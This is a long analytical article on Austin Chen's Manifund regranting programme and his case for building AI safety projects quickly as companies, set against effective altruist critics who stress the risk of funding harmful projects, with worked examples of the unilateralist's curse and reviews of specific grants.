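# Austin Chen's case for building fast in AI safety, and the effective altruist case for caution

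## Austin Chen, Manifund and how its grants are decided

Austin Chen is a software engineer and founder in San Francisco who runs Manifund, a small charity that passes donors' money to projects, most of them in AI safety. He belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Chen thinks the AI safety field deliberates too much and builds too little, and that it needs many independent funders instead of the few committees it has now. He has put these views into practice at Manifund. His critics, most of whom also belong to EA, answer that a badly chosen project can do harm as well as waste money, and that when one organisation takes a risk, the harm often falls on other people.

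An AI safety project is work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI does serious damage, such as six months of one researcher's work, a test for dangerous knowledge in a model, a think tank, or a series of videos. Much of the money comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (CG), which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are smaller. All three mostly wait for applications and then assess them.

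Chen worked at Google and the startup Streamlit before cofounding Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In autumn 2026, he wrote that all three founders had since left Manifold. Manifund grew out of Manifold almost by accident, as Chen and Van Nostrand recounted in a recorded conversation about unusual ways to run a startup. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered about $500,000 so that Manifold's traders could turn their winnings into gifts to charity, and it wanted a registered charity to receive the money. Chen could have paid to use another charity's legal status, but he already had odder schemes in mind and did not want to depend on someone else's permission or risk tolerance, so he set up a new charity. Manifund's legal name is still Manifold for Charity.

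The charity now also runs Mox, a workspace and events venue in San Francisco, and Surplus, an incubator for founders who build software for the public good. Mox opened in February 2025. A year later it had 183 active members and had hosted 377 events, according to Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says* (2026). Mox has rented rooms to frontier AI companies for staff retreats, Chen wrote, and has lent space for free to people making protest signs.

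### From proposal to payment

Manifund works roughly like Kickstarter for charities. Anyone can post a proposal on its site, describing the project, the minimum funding it needs to start and a deadline. Manifund tells applicants that the project goes ahead if donors together offer that minimum in time.

An open door lets in a lot of junk. Manifund runs proposals through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, then flags the suspect ones and hides them from the main feed until they attract some funding. Chen finds the filter helpful on balance because so many low-quality AI submissions arrive, though he accepts that Pangram's 99.9% accuracy figure is overstated. In one case he came round after talking to the applicant, a Chinese-speaking student whose AI-written proposal had put him off, and made a small grant. (He has also disclosed a $10,000 personal investment in Pangram.)

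Seldon Labs, a company that trains and invests in AI security startups, used this process to seek funding for a second batch of five to ten teams. It described its founders' backgrounds, its first batch's results, the $53,000 it had received from SFF over the previous year, and the ways the plan could fail, including that the startups might drift away from safety-critical problems. In the public comments, one person vouched for the founders. Another, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, asked what the first batch had achieved that would not have happened anyway, and cofounder Esben Kran replied with a list that included at least $565,000 of investment in the startups.

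Going by the dates on the comments, Chen had approved the project about a month before Segerie asked, so approval on Manifund can come before public questions. In his three-line approval, Chen wrote that Mox had been happy to host Seldon's first batch, that the founders were doing good work, and that he looked forward to more. He was approving a group he had already hosted. The case is unusual because the money bought a stake in a for-profit company, with any returns going back to the funder's Manifund account, whereas an ordinary grant buys no stake.

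The commitment can come from a donor who picks the project directly or from a regrantor, a person chosen to grant a budget at their own discretion, without a committee decision. Regrantors publish a short explanation of each grant. They can read the site's proposals, but Manifund would rather they looked for projects themselves, and it expects most regrants to start with a conversation. One endorsement often brings others. When the research group Timaeus posted its first proposal, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, funded it, and two more regrantors then added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. Donors who have paid into a regrantor's budget cannot veto the regrantor's grants. Manifund's *Ways to give* says this is because a veto would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better.

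Next the recipient signs Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, which states, "The Charity has not yet decided to give this grant." At that point, someone has only recommended it. Staff then review the application and, if they approve it, release the money to the recipient's account on the site, from which the recipient withdraws it. The process can take less than a week from recommendation to bank account.

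### What the staff check covers

When it launched regranting in 2023, Manifund described the check as making sure a grant was "legitimate, legal, and aligned with our mission". Manifund's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, an early set of public staff notes, describes the test in practice as whether a grant is for the public's benefit and whether it is charitable or scientific. Under the programme's rules, charities and individuals can receive regrants, companies sometimes can after further checks, and political campaigns cannot.

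In practice the check is light. Chen has said he reads the proposal to see whether it is eligible for charitable funding and briefly searches for the recipient online, for instance on LinkedIn. For grants above roughly $10,000, he is further reassured by the backing of donors or regrantors. Asked whether he would catch an applicant who falsely claimed a Yale degree, he said he might well not, but that he would be less likely to miss it on a larger grant. He also relies on strangers to raise concerns, which had led Manifund to pause two of about 160 grants when he said this. He leaves it to the funders to judge whether a project is a good idea.

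Manifund reserves the right to refuse a grant for any reason, though it expects "to often defer" to its regrantors. What appears to be an earlier version of the same page has "strongly defer" instead. The rules on regrantors funding their own projects also seem to have tightened. The earlier version allowed this with more scrutiny, while the later one allows it only in certain circumstances, applies a stricter bar, and generally rules out regrantors paying their own salaries.

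This published procedure doesn't require anyone to estimate whether a project could do harm, unless "aligned with our mission" is read as including that. Staff could stop a dangerous grant if they noticed it, but the regrantor is mainly responsible for noticing.

Under the contract, Manifund can ask for a progress report every six months after making a grant. It can also withhold or reclaim funds if the recipient misleads it, abandons the work or damages Manifund's reputation. These controls cover how the recipient spends the grant. Manifund accepts no liability if the project itself has bad consequences, and the recipient agrees to cover any claims that result.

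The staff member who wrote the early notes, then 21, also said the team was "pretty loose" about accounting and kept all the money in one pot. She or he was uneasy about controlling millions of dollars alongside Chen, who was fond of moving fast and breaking things. The notes date from Manifund's first period, and the charity now publishes its finances.

### How a committee decides

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), by contrast, assigns every application to a principal investigator, who writes up the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, it also tries to screen out grants with too high a chance of leaving the world much worse off, beyond wasting money. The fund is particularly worried about work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI seem safe.

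At LTFF, fund managers score each proposal and fund those whose average score is high enough, according to a commenter on Manifund's launch announcement who had experience of the fund. He rather liked the averaging and thought he made better grants in a team. Averaging stops a single enthusiast from funding a proposal that colleagues think is harmful. On Manifund, a regrantor with a large enough budget can fund such a proposal alone, provided staff let the grant through. Other regrantors who think the project is a mistake can comment but not vote.

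Manifund sees letting regrantors decide alone as an advantage, since they will back more speculative work. One of its 2025 regrantors, Aidan O'Gara, already made grants at Longview, another funder in the field, and part of the appeal was that he could make grants Longview might not want to endorse in public. But Chen agreed in a 2023 reply to a commenter that voting makes sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, and said that below about $20,000 he leaned towards moving faster.

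Manifund decides on grants in a week or less, much faster than SFF. Chen recalls that SFF took about five months one year to decide on Manifund's own application, which ended in a $90,000 grant, and he put SFF's usual time at two to three months. The SFF figures come from one applicant's memory, and a fund deciding on larger sums has more to check.

Regrantors also give smaller grants, mostly between $5,000 and $50,000, while Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000. Manifund discourages its regrantors from funding organisations that have already raised $1 million, because it assumes the big funders know about them. Regrantors can still pool their budgets to make larger grants, as three did to give $339,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

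Manifund also publishes far more about its grants. Its site shows who gave, who received, how much and why, and it sends applicants with sensitive projects to other funders. Chen wishes CG would publish its internal analyses of grants above $10 million. However, Manifund has not named the donors behind its earlier AI safety regranting, a compromise Chen says he is still unhappy with.

### The programme since 2023

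The regranting model came from the FTX Future Fund, which by Manifund's account gave out around $100 million over its six-month programme. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and some people who had liked the model asked Chen to run it again. An anonymous donor put up most of the money and chose about five well-known AI safety experts, who each had roughly $300,000 to give away. Manifund chose about eight more people, whom Chen thought the field undervalued, and used a grant from SFF to give them $50,000 each to regrant. The programme launched in 2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, who were all volunteers. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

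Because regrantors have so much freedom, it matters a lot who picks them. One early commenter complained that Rachel Weinberg, who built the site and was by then married to Chen, had received one of the $50,000 budgets without much experience. Chen answered that he and Weinberg held budgets mainly to test their own product, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that anyone could judge her grants for themselves.

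Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced its first ten regrantors, each with $100,000 or more to give. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Manifund looked for people with good taste, time to spare and contacts the large funders lacked, and mostly avoided professional grantmakers. The group grew to 13 and gave away $2 million.

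Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* set out plans ranging from a repeat of that programme to a $5 million version, in which 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000. That would use $4 million, leaving about $1 million to top up the regrantors who did well. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own, especially AI company employees, to join as self-funded regrantors. Manifund mainly provides them with a service, handling the contracts, transfers and charity paperwork while they decide where their money goes.

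By autumn 2026 Manifund had, by its own count, funded 520 projects and paid out $18 million. Less than a third of that money, $5.64 million, went through regranting, the model Manifund is best known for. The rest came by other routes, including donors who chose projects directly and outside programmes that make their payments through Manifund, such as the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants.

Manifund is small. Chen estimated that it moved about $10 million in a year with two full-time staff, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion for EA as a whole. Mox has its own team, which numbered five in March 2026. Chen has never taken a salary from Manifund. The charity relies mainly on a 5% fee, which would bring in at most $500,000 on $10 million. It prefers the fee to separate fundraising because donors' willingness to pay shows whether the service is worth its cost. In autumn 2026 Chen estimated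 its unrestricted funds at about $400,000, or three to six months of spending, with Mox the main drain.

Chen says none of Manifund's money has ever come from CG. Manifund did draft a request in its early days, the *OpenPhil Grant Application*, which sought funds for more regrantors, bigger budgets for the best of them, and a full-time grantmaker on staff to evaluate grants and assess the regrantors.

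## Chen's case for shipping, revenue and many independent funders

Chen still runs a grant programme, but he thinks many new AI safety projects would do better as companies, with investors and, if possible, paying customers. The fullest statement of this view is *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026), an essay by Carol N and Austin (the name Chen uses on the EA Forum). Carol N, the main author, is a pseudonym of Caroline Ellison, who had started at Manifund that week. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed this two months later.

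The essay treats a company as one more legal structure for doing good. When a customer buys something useful, both sides gain. But a company can only earn money from things it can withhold from people who don't pay, and only from people who can afford them. A charity can work on things that don't meet those conditions, but it has to please donors. Either way, an organisation tends to drift towards whatever funds it. So founders should ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people could pay for it.

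Ben Stewart, who works at Longview and used to work at CG, wrote the longest reply, speaking only for himself. He agreed that founders should consider starting companies, but thought the essay played down the drawbacks and drew the wrong lesson from the money about to reach the field.

### Feedback from paying users

Carol N and Austin Chen estimate that a charity that lives on donations goes 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds. Its funders are often guessing what people in the future would want. A company can find out within days, sometimes seconds, whether people want its product by seeing whether they buy it. Chen applies this reasoning to charities too. In 2026 he told Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind the forum LessWrong, that it was a great thing when EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, began charging for tickets, because the sales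 set at least some lower bound on the conference's value.

Chen also argues for making grants quickly. A commenter on the Habryka conversation preferred a slower process, in which several people weigh in before a grant goes ahead. Chen answered that funders can easily miss the harm done by delay when they look back at their results. An applicant who hears back in days can quit a job, launch the project or hire a key employee. After a two-month wait, the applicant may do none of these, which leaves the funder with no project to look back on. Chen thinks money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, so the field should worry less about choosing projects better and more about getting them started.

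The essay advises founders to use revenue as a proxy for doing good and to keep thinking about the mission. It doesn't claim that profit proves a company is doing good. Companies also make money from addictive products, from shutting out competitors and from harm that falls on other people.

Revenue is a better proxy when customers want the same thing as the founder. This problem came up when Chen and Habryka discussed 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Chen suggested that groups like it could charge employers for each person they place. Habryka objected that 80,000 Hours exists to tell people what the most useful job is, and the most useful employer may not be the one that pays the most. Chen agreed that he wouldn't want it to send everyone to the leading AI companies for the fees, but he stayed open to the idea because an organisation has to capture some of the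 value it creates. From the fees, 80,000 Hours would learn very quickly whether employers liked its candidates, but not whether those people had gone to the right jobs. Revenue can help an organisation move faster without helping it choose better goals, and here it might lead to worse career advice.

### More companies, and the sum about tax

Carol N and Austin Chen say nonprofit culture centers on sacrifice, care and deep thought, while company culture centers on action and frequent releases. They value both, but think AI safety has so many nonprofits that it could use "some more shipping energy".

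Their bigger argument is that a company can grow more easily than a charity. A company can sell shares, reinvest its revenue and attract staff by offering them part of the business. A charity can charge customers but can't sell shares. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies, and both said they did so to be able to grow.

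The obvious cost of being a company is tax. A donor taxed at 37% can give $100 of income to a charity, but has only $63 of it left for anything that isn't deductible. The charity therefore receives about 59% more (100/63 ≈ 1.59). The essay argues that an added 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth far more than this tax advantage.

To check this, call the company's ordinary size 1, so the charity's size is 1.59. If the company has a 90% chance of staying at 1 and a 10% chance of reaching 10, its expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The company's expected size is larger than the charity's if its added chance of tenfold growth, p, satisfies 1 + 9p > 1.59, so p must be above about 6.5%.

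The 10% is an illustration, and the essay gives no evidence for it. The calculation also assumes that an organisation ten times as big does ten times as much good. If it does only six times as much, the company's expected value is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, which is lower than the charity's. A fairly modest drift from the mission would also cancel the company's advantage. If chasing revenue made it a fifth less useful at every size, its expected value would be 1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, again lower than the charity's.

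The tax penalty can be smaller than the essay suggests, which strengthens Chen's case. Charities can invest in companies, and Manifund often does this for its donors, as it did with Seldon Labs. Donors can deduct their gifts to Manifund, so a startup that raises money this way also gets untaxed dollars.

Stewart questioned the link between an organisation's size and how much good it does. He thinks a few organisations make far more profit than the rest and a few have far more impact, though he suspects the gap is smaller for impact. To reach the top in either, founders usually have to be obsessed with it, and they can't be obsessed with both, so the most profitable projects and the most beneficial ones will tend to be different. They also differ because profit depends on how much customers can pay, and the people who most need help usually can't pay much.

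He didn't much care whether a company existed if it made a lot of money but did only a little good, and he thought one that did a lot of good but made only a little money could probably have been a nonprofit. He allowed for exceptions, but thought founders should start out more doubtful about setting up as a company than the essay would make them.

Chen accepted the general point. He said he wouldn't give more charitable money to Nvidia or SpaceX, and that big companies aren't obviously the most useful ones. He then moved on to how companies reward their founders, without answering Stewart's objection. The growth argument assumes that size and doing good still go together among the largest companies, and Stewart thinks they don't.

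Carol N and Chen do list work that suits a nonprofit better: research for publication, public advocacy, anything for people or animals that can't pay, and watchdog work, since watchdogs shouldn't take money from the AI companies they watch. This covers much of what AI safety organisations do now. They suggest that companies worried about investor pressure become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Carol N and Chen admit that the law does little to enforce the public purpose.

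### Too much money for a few grantmakers

In a 2025 talk, Chen estimated that the world was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and $100 million to $500 million on AI safety, mostly through grants. He expected safety spending to rise steeply, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI staff would soon have billions in shares to give away. By the following summer, he and Carol N were writing about a hundredfold increase.

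Others expect a lot of money too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by CG's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. AI safety would get only part of that, since the figure covers every cause. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that Anthropic has since gone public. He also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and how exposed the field's funding was to such a crash. One person he consulted passed on an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that the chance of a crash was 10%, but would have guessed higher.

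Very few people decide where this money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number at perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. If each of them can handle only so much, a hundredfold rise would take 3,000 to 6,000. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that for lack of grantmakers much of the new money might take years to spend. (CG is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

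Chen and Carol N doubt that the field can solve the problem by hiring, and they compare a handful of big funders to central planners. They write that even wise planners struggle to match a market, where companies grow if customers value them and shrink if not. Stewart found it strange to look for a different kind of money just when a lot of charitable money may be coming. If it does come, Stewart argued, grants should get bigger and faster, and the next few years may be the best time ever to start an ambitious nonprofit.

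Chen's answer was "funder chicken", his term for funders who each wait for another to pay for a project. It had happened to him while he was raising money for Mox and for Surplus, his startup incubator. Each funder would ask why the other wasn't paying, and weeks or months went by. Investors compete to get into a promising startup early because early investors get more of the company for each dollar. Donors get no shares, and if someone else pays for the project, they have more left for other things, so everyone would rather go last. Lightcone Commons, the funding platform Habryka has since built, gives the same explanation.

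Stewart expected the problem to ease once funders had more money than good projects. Carol N wasn't so sure, and asked what was holding the large funders back. More money will help if they are short of it, but they will be just as slow when they are richer if they are mainly afraid of funding something harmful or flooding the field with weak projects. Stewart saw grounds for optimism but didn't want to speak for any funder, and only the funders can answer Carol N's question.

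Habryka's platform is meant to fix funder chicken without turning charities into companies. Funders can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. When two of them want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $75,000 of a $100,000 project and the second pays $25,000. The platform has completed its first round.

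Chen also wants new organisations to start as companies and raise money from many small and medium-sized investors, as technology startups do. CG and other large funders would come in at the end and pay for good work through prizes and retroactive funding, which means paying for a project after its results can be judged. Early investors would back projects they expected the large funders to reward. Chen compares this to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government promised to buy Covid vaccines before anyone had finished developing them.

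Stewart pointed out that several people have tried to use measures of impact to steer money, without much success so far. Chen said the judging would be far from trivial and would take teams of careful grantmakers. But under his plan they would judge finished work, for which there is more evidence, and a slow decision would no longer stop a project from starting.

Stewart also questioned whether venture capital is as efficient as Chen thinks. Using an AI model's estimates, he calculated that venture capital firms invest $425 billion to $513 billion a year with 60,000 to 100,000 employees, or roughly $4 million to $8 million per employee. By his figures, CG gives away about $1 billion with about 170 staff. That is $5.9 million per employee, within the range for venture capital, which invests more in total because it employs far more people.

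These rough numbers weaken the idea that investors have found a quicker way to place money, but they barely affect Chen's argument for having many funders. At CG's rate, giving away $10 billion a year would take 1,700 people, and Habryka thought that much new AI safety money was plausible as early as 2027. Those people would need employers, and venture capital reached its present size through many separate firms. Stewart agreed that a more diverse set of funders would be good.

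His other objection to copying venture capital is harder to answer. An investor who puts $100,000 into a startup can lose at most $100,000, because bankruptcy caps the loss. Since the possible gain has no cap, it makes sense to back many long shots. But the harm a project can do to the rest of the world has no cap either, and in AI safety the worst case is extinction. A funder who cares about the world has to count that harm, which doesn't appear in an investor's accounts.

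### Making successful founders rich

Chen also wants people who build something valuable to gain the money and standing to back the next founders. He says this is how Silicon Valley works, where founders sell their companies, then invest in younger ones and advise them. In charity, someone can build a very useful organisation and still, in Chen's words, have to "pray that the grant evaluators up above agree".

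His example is Joey Savoie, who created Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. Savoie now advises donors. Chen wishes Savoie had become rich instead and could fund things without persuading anyone. Chen would also like Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, to have far more money for promising projects that don't fit MATS. He says this is partly why Manifund runs regranting.

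Chen thinks companies, through shares and pay, are much better than charities at settling who deserves what. Stewart disagreed, arguing that chief executives are paid a lot for many reasons, including their influence over the boards that set their pay, and that some senior engineers probably contributed more than their chief executive for a small fraction of the money. Letting pay decide would also shift the judgement from grantmakers to company boards, whose incentives lead them away from doing good. When Stewart decides whom to trust, he considers how well they think, their character and their record, and gives very little weight to what they earn.

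He was reasonably confident that Savoie had steered much more money through his charities than Savoie could have expected to earn and give away. But he granted that companies reward extreme success far better than charities do, and thought charitable funders should fix that.

Stewart's argument about pay is more convincing than Chen's, because Jensen Huang's fortune is a poor measure of how much good Nvidia does. But Chen cares about independence at least as much as fairness. Savoie directs other people's money, so he still has to convince the donors, whereas a rich founder can act alone. The case for caution starts from the risk that a founder acting alone is wrong.

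### Surplus

Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups that Chen announced in June 2026, puts these ideas into practice (Austin, 2026, in *Surplus*). It offers each startup $100,000, office space at Mox, weekly mentoring and a cohort of about ten founders. In return, it gets a claim on future shares, priced as if the company were worth at most $2 million, which gives it about 5% before later investors dilute its stake. Chen writes that a committed nonprofit might get a grant, "but we'll try to argue you out of this".

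Chen was looking for three kinds of project: AI tools that help people reason and cooperate, websites that explain important ideas to the public, and software for the EA and AI safety communities. He wanted founders who were fast, iterative and got things done, and who were also "loving, wholesome, earnest", honourable, and a little naughty. One commenter noticed that about half of Chen's example organisations were nonprofits, or nonprofit projects inside companies, and asked how they were supposed to make money.

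Habryka had asked Chen much the same question about the public websites. Habryka had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and it had earned nothing. Chen agreed that public websites were the hardest category to earn money from. He hoped some future funder would reward good work of that kind after it was done.

Surplus tells founders to expect business from charities funded by Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. A startup that sells to those charities gets quick feedback, but its customers are spending grant money. Whether they can keep paying depends on the same AI fortunes, and on the same donors and grantmakers whose judgement Chen hoped to rely on less.

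By early July Chen had raised $1.5 million, interviewed 20 founders and begun sending out acceptances, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. The programme was due to end on 16 October, when the founders would pitch to investors and charitable funders. By early December, seven weeks after that date, little was publicly known about what they had built. It was too soon to judge their effect on AI safety, though some could have found customers or investors by then.

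Seldon Labs, the AI security accelerator that sought money through Manifund, is further along. It says companies from its first batch won contracts with AI developers including xAI and Anthropic. So a small accelerator can produce safety companies that AI developers will pay, but the contracts are weaker evidence that anyone is safer, since a developer may buy whatever helps it release its next model.

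Chen also expects some startups to fail. An early version of the programme's website, Manifund and Lightcone's *Surplus*, told founders that both organisations would be excited to hire people like them even if their projects failed. This addresses the risk that a project fails, but Habryka was more worried about projects that succeed and do harm.

Habryka had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting incubators, usually because they had never built the kind of thing they wanted to incubate. Chen had built such things, and Habryka was tentatively in favour of his incubator. But when the two took turns criticising each other, Habryka said Chen was missing something about being careful around people, and that he could picture Chen taking a liking to some "crazy sociopath". He said that anyone trying to influence AI should put a lot of effort into working out whether they are helping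 or hurting, and that Chen has a deep distaste for that kind of worrying. He argued that if Chen kept building infrastructure, some of the people who used it would make the world worse, and would then have every reason to stop others from talking about it openly.

Chen thanked Habryka and didn't argue, but he criticized him for picking a public fight with Scott Alexander that year, which seemed "really dumb". Habryka conceded that he might be handling such things badly, but he wouldn't accept a culture in which people protect the powerful from being asked whether they have done harm.

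## The worry about harmful and unvetted projects, and what the record shows

Most people who want more caution accept that slow funding has drawbacks. But they object that a bad AI safety project can harm everyone, while a failed startup loses only its investors' money. Stewart made this argument in his reply to Carol N and Austin.

Chen agrees that a grant can do great harm. He has written that if one does, it is important to know who paid for it, which is why he worries about anonymous giving. Knowing who paid helps people hold funders to account afterwards, but his critics want somebody to stop such a grant before it is made.

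### How a safety project can do harm

One way a safety project can do harm is by speeding up AI itself. Safety researchers need to understand and measure powerful models, and AI companies can use the same findings to build stronger ones. A benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, helps people spot a dangerous model but also gives developers a target to train toward. ARM Fund screens for this harm, among others.

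A project can also discredit the whole field with officials or the public. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly from an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI, another campaign group, condemned violence. The incident was unrelated to any Manifund grant, but an official who hears of it may be less willing to meet anyone who campaigns about AI risk.

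A weak team that starts first can crowd out a better one by using up the contacts and goodwill. The regrantor Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, partly because he could think of no other group in France doing this kind of policy work. Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, thought the group was doing good work but worried that its leaders were inexperienced given how fast it was growing. Being the only such group in a country is a good reason to fund it, but it also means that officials there have no other group to judge the field by if it does poorly.

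Another worry is that a project could spread dangerous information. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spent $190,000 of his regranting budget on about 3,600 test questions on hazardous knowledge about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The questions became WMDP, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes as the standard benchmark for checking whether researchers have removed such knowledge from a model. Anyone who writes a test like that has to make sure people can't learn the hazardous knowledge from the questions.

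Grantmakers often turn projects down because they can't tell whether any of this applies. Scott Alexander's ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he apologised to the rest, saying that some had great ideas that nobody had been able to evaluate deeply enough. A later funder sees only that the project has no money, and may fund it without knowing that better-informed people refused it for good reasons. This problem is called adverse selection. Neel Nanda considered it when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship. His note in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* explained that the project had been overlooked, so "there's not adverse selection in funding this".

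### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of ten well-meaning people can fund a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it gets funded, and that person is likely to have overestimated it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it's too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by talking it over or deferring to the majority.

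A made-up example gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. A harmful project is worth −1 and a good one +1. Each funder's estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the funder backs the project if that estimate is above zero.

| Who has to agree | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the good project |
|---|---|---|
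| One funder deciding alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten funders | 82% | nearly 100% |
| Any three of ten | 20% | nearly 100% |
| The average of all ten estimates | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| All ten, each with a veto | nearly 0% | 18% |

Letting any one of ten funders approve a project, instead of relying on a single funder, raises the good project's chance of funding by 16 percentage points and the harmful project's by 66. If a share *h* of proposals is harmful and the stakes are equal, the change is worthwhile only when 16(1 − *h*) is greater than 66*h*, which requires *h* to be below about 19%. The last row shows the reverse problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also discuss. When every funder has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and most good projects go unfunded.

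Real regrantors differ from the ones in the example, and most of the differences help Chen's case. They can read each other's explanations and the public comments, so their errors aren't independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of funding the harmful project would be 16%, the same as for one person. Regrantors also don't all look at every proposal. If only two of the ten did, the chance would be 29%. And seven of the eight projects that received the most in Manifund's 2025 programme had more than one regrantor behind them, although some of the later regrantors may have been following the first.

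But Chen also wants funders who think differently from each other. He has complained that too many of the evaluators at Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, come from one circle. People from different circles notice different good projects. For the same reason, their mistakes are more independent, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse when any one of them can act alone.

Manifund's staff can refuse a grant. If they stopped half the harmful projects that regrantors backed, and none of the good ones, letting any one of ten regrantors fund a project would be better than relying on a single unchecked judge, as long as fewer than about 39% of proposals were harmful. Screening this accurately would take a better check than the brief one Chen has described. Lightcone Commons allows no vetoes on what its evaluators recommend, but each funder still decides where the money goes.

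The assumption that harms and benefits are equally large helps Chen's case most. If harms are three times as large as benefits and no easier to spot, the 19% drops to about 7%. The dangerous projects are the ones that look fine to a sensible person in a hurry. A project that was plainly worth −3 would be less of a worry, since even with ten independent funders it would get backed only about 1% of the time.

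Requiring three backers out of ten removes most of the problem in this example but takes longer. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many proposals are harmful and how bad they are, and nobody has measured either.

### What happened to some of the grants

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms as it trains. Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland and so knew things that a distant donor could not. Richardson calls this the sweet spot for regranting. Hoogland said the money let the group start months earlier and the public backing helped it with later funders. Timaeus went on to publish numerous papers. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. CG gave Resolution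 $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to date.

Manifund's staff calculated in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) what the early donors would have made if Timaeus had been a startup. They credited Timaeus with $32 million, a fifth of Resolution's grant, and divided that by the $599,700 it had raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had put into regranting in total.

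This leaves out dilution, which happens when each new group of investors takes a share of a company and shrinks everyone else's. If donors in each of the next three years had bought 20% of the credit, the 2023 donors would have kept about half their original share (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The return would then be about 27-fold, or $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget.

Money raised later shows that other funders were impressed, but an organisation that raised $160 million and then sped up dangerous AI would score just as well. I would worry more about this measure than about the multiple, except that Manifund has little else to go on. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, so the regrant mainly saved time.

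The nearest thing to a failure in Richardson's review is minor. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research for 2024. Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000, and other donors, including CG under its old name, gave $17,000 more. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half the upvotes of the previous edition. Leech never made the glossy version for policymakers, because CG decided not to fund it. The leftover money went towards the next edition. Richardson would still have approved the grant, though Nanda was less keen on it in hindsight.

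Richardson did criticise one grant as possibly harmful. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. Richardson pointed out that AI companies were short of good signals to train their models on, and that new benchmarks might supply them. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had exclusive access to all of it except a held-back portion. Richardson thought that advancing AI capabilities makes a global catastrophe more likely, but accepted that others disagree.

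The proposal was confidential, so Richardson couldn't tell who would own the benchmark or whether it would speed anything up. This is awkward for Chen's argument that openness keeps regrantors honest, because outsiders had the least information about the grant Richardson most wanted to question. Manifund steers sensitive projects to other funders, but this one went ahead with very little public detail.

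Chen added a note to the review saying he wasn't calling any of these grants bad. He was complaining that a single, very busy regrantor had given a large sum to an organisation that already had money. The same applied to $250,000 that Hendrycks gave to a publishing platform run by his own organisation. Hendrycks objected that the platform was only a couple of weeks old and that WMDP would have been a fairer example.

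By mid-2026 the regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Manifund lists the giver, amount and date of each grant, and often the reasons for it, but not its results. Nobody has gone through the list to count the grants that did harm. Manifund argues that a few big successes can prove the programme's value. That argument works if the worst a grant can do is waste its money, but it doesn't address the concern that a grant can do much more harm than that.

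### The Future Fund's review, and regrantors who don't spend

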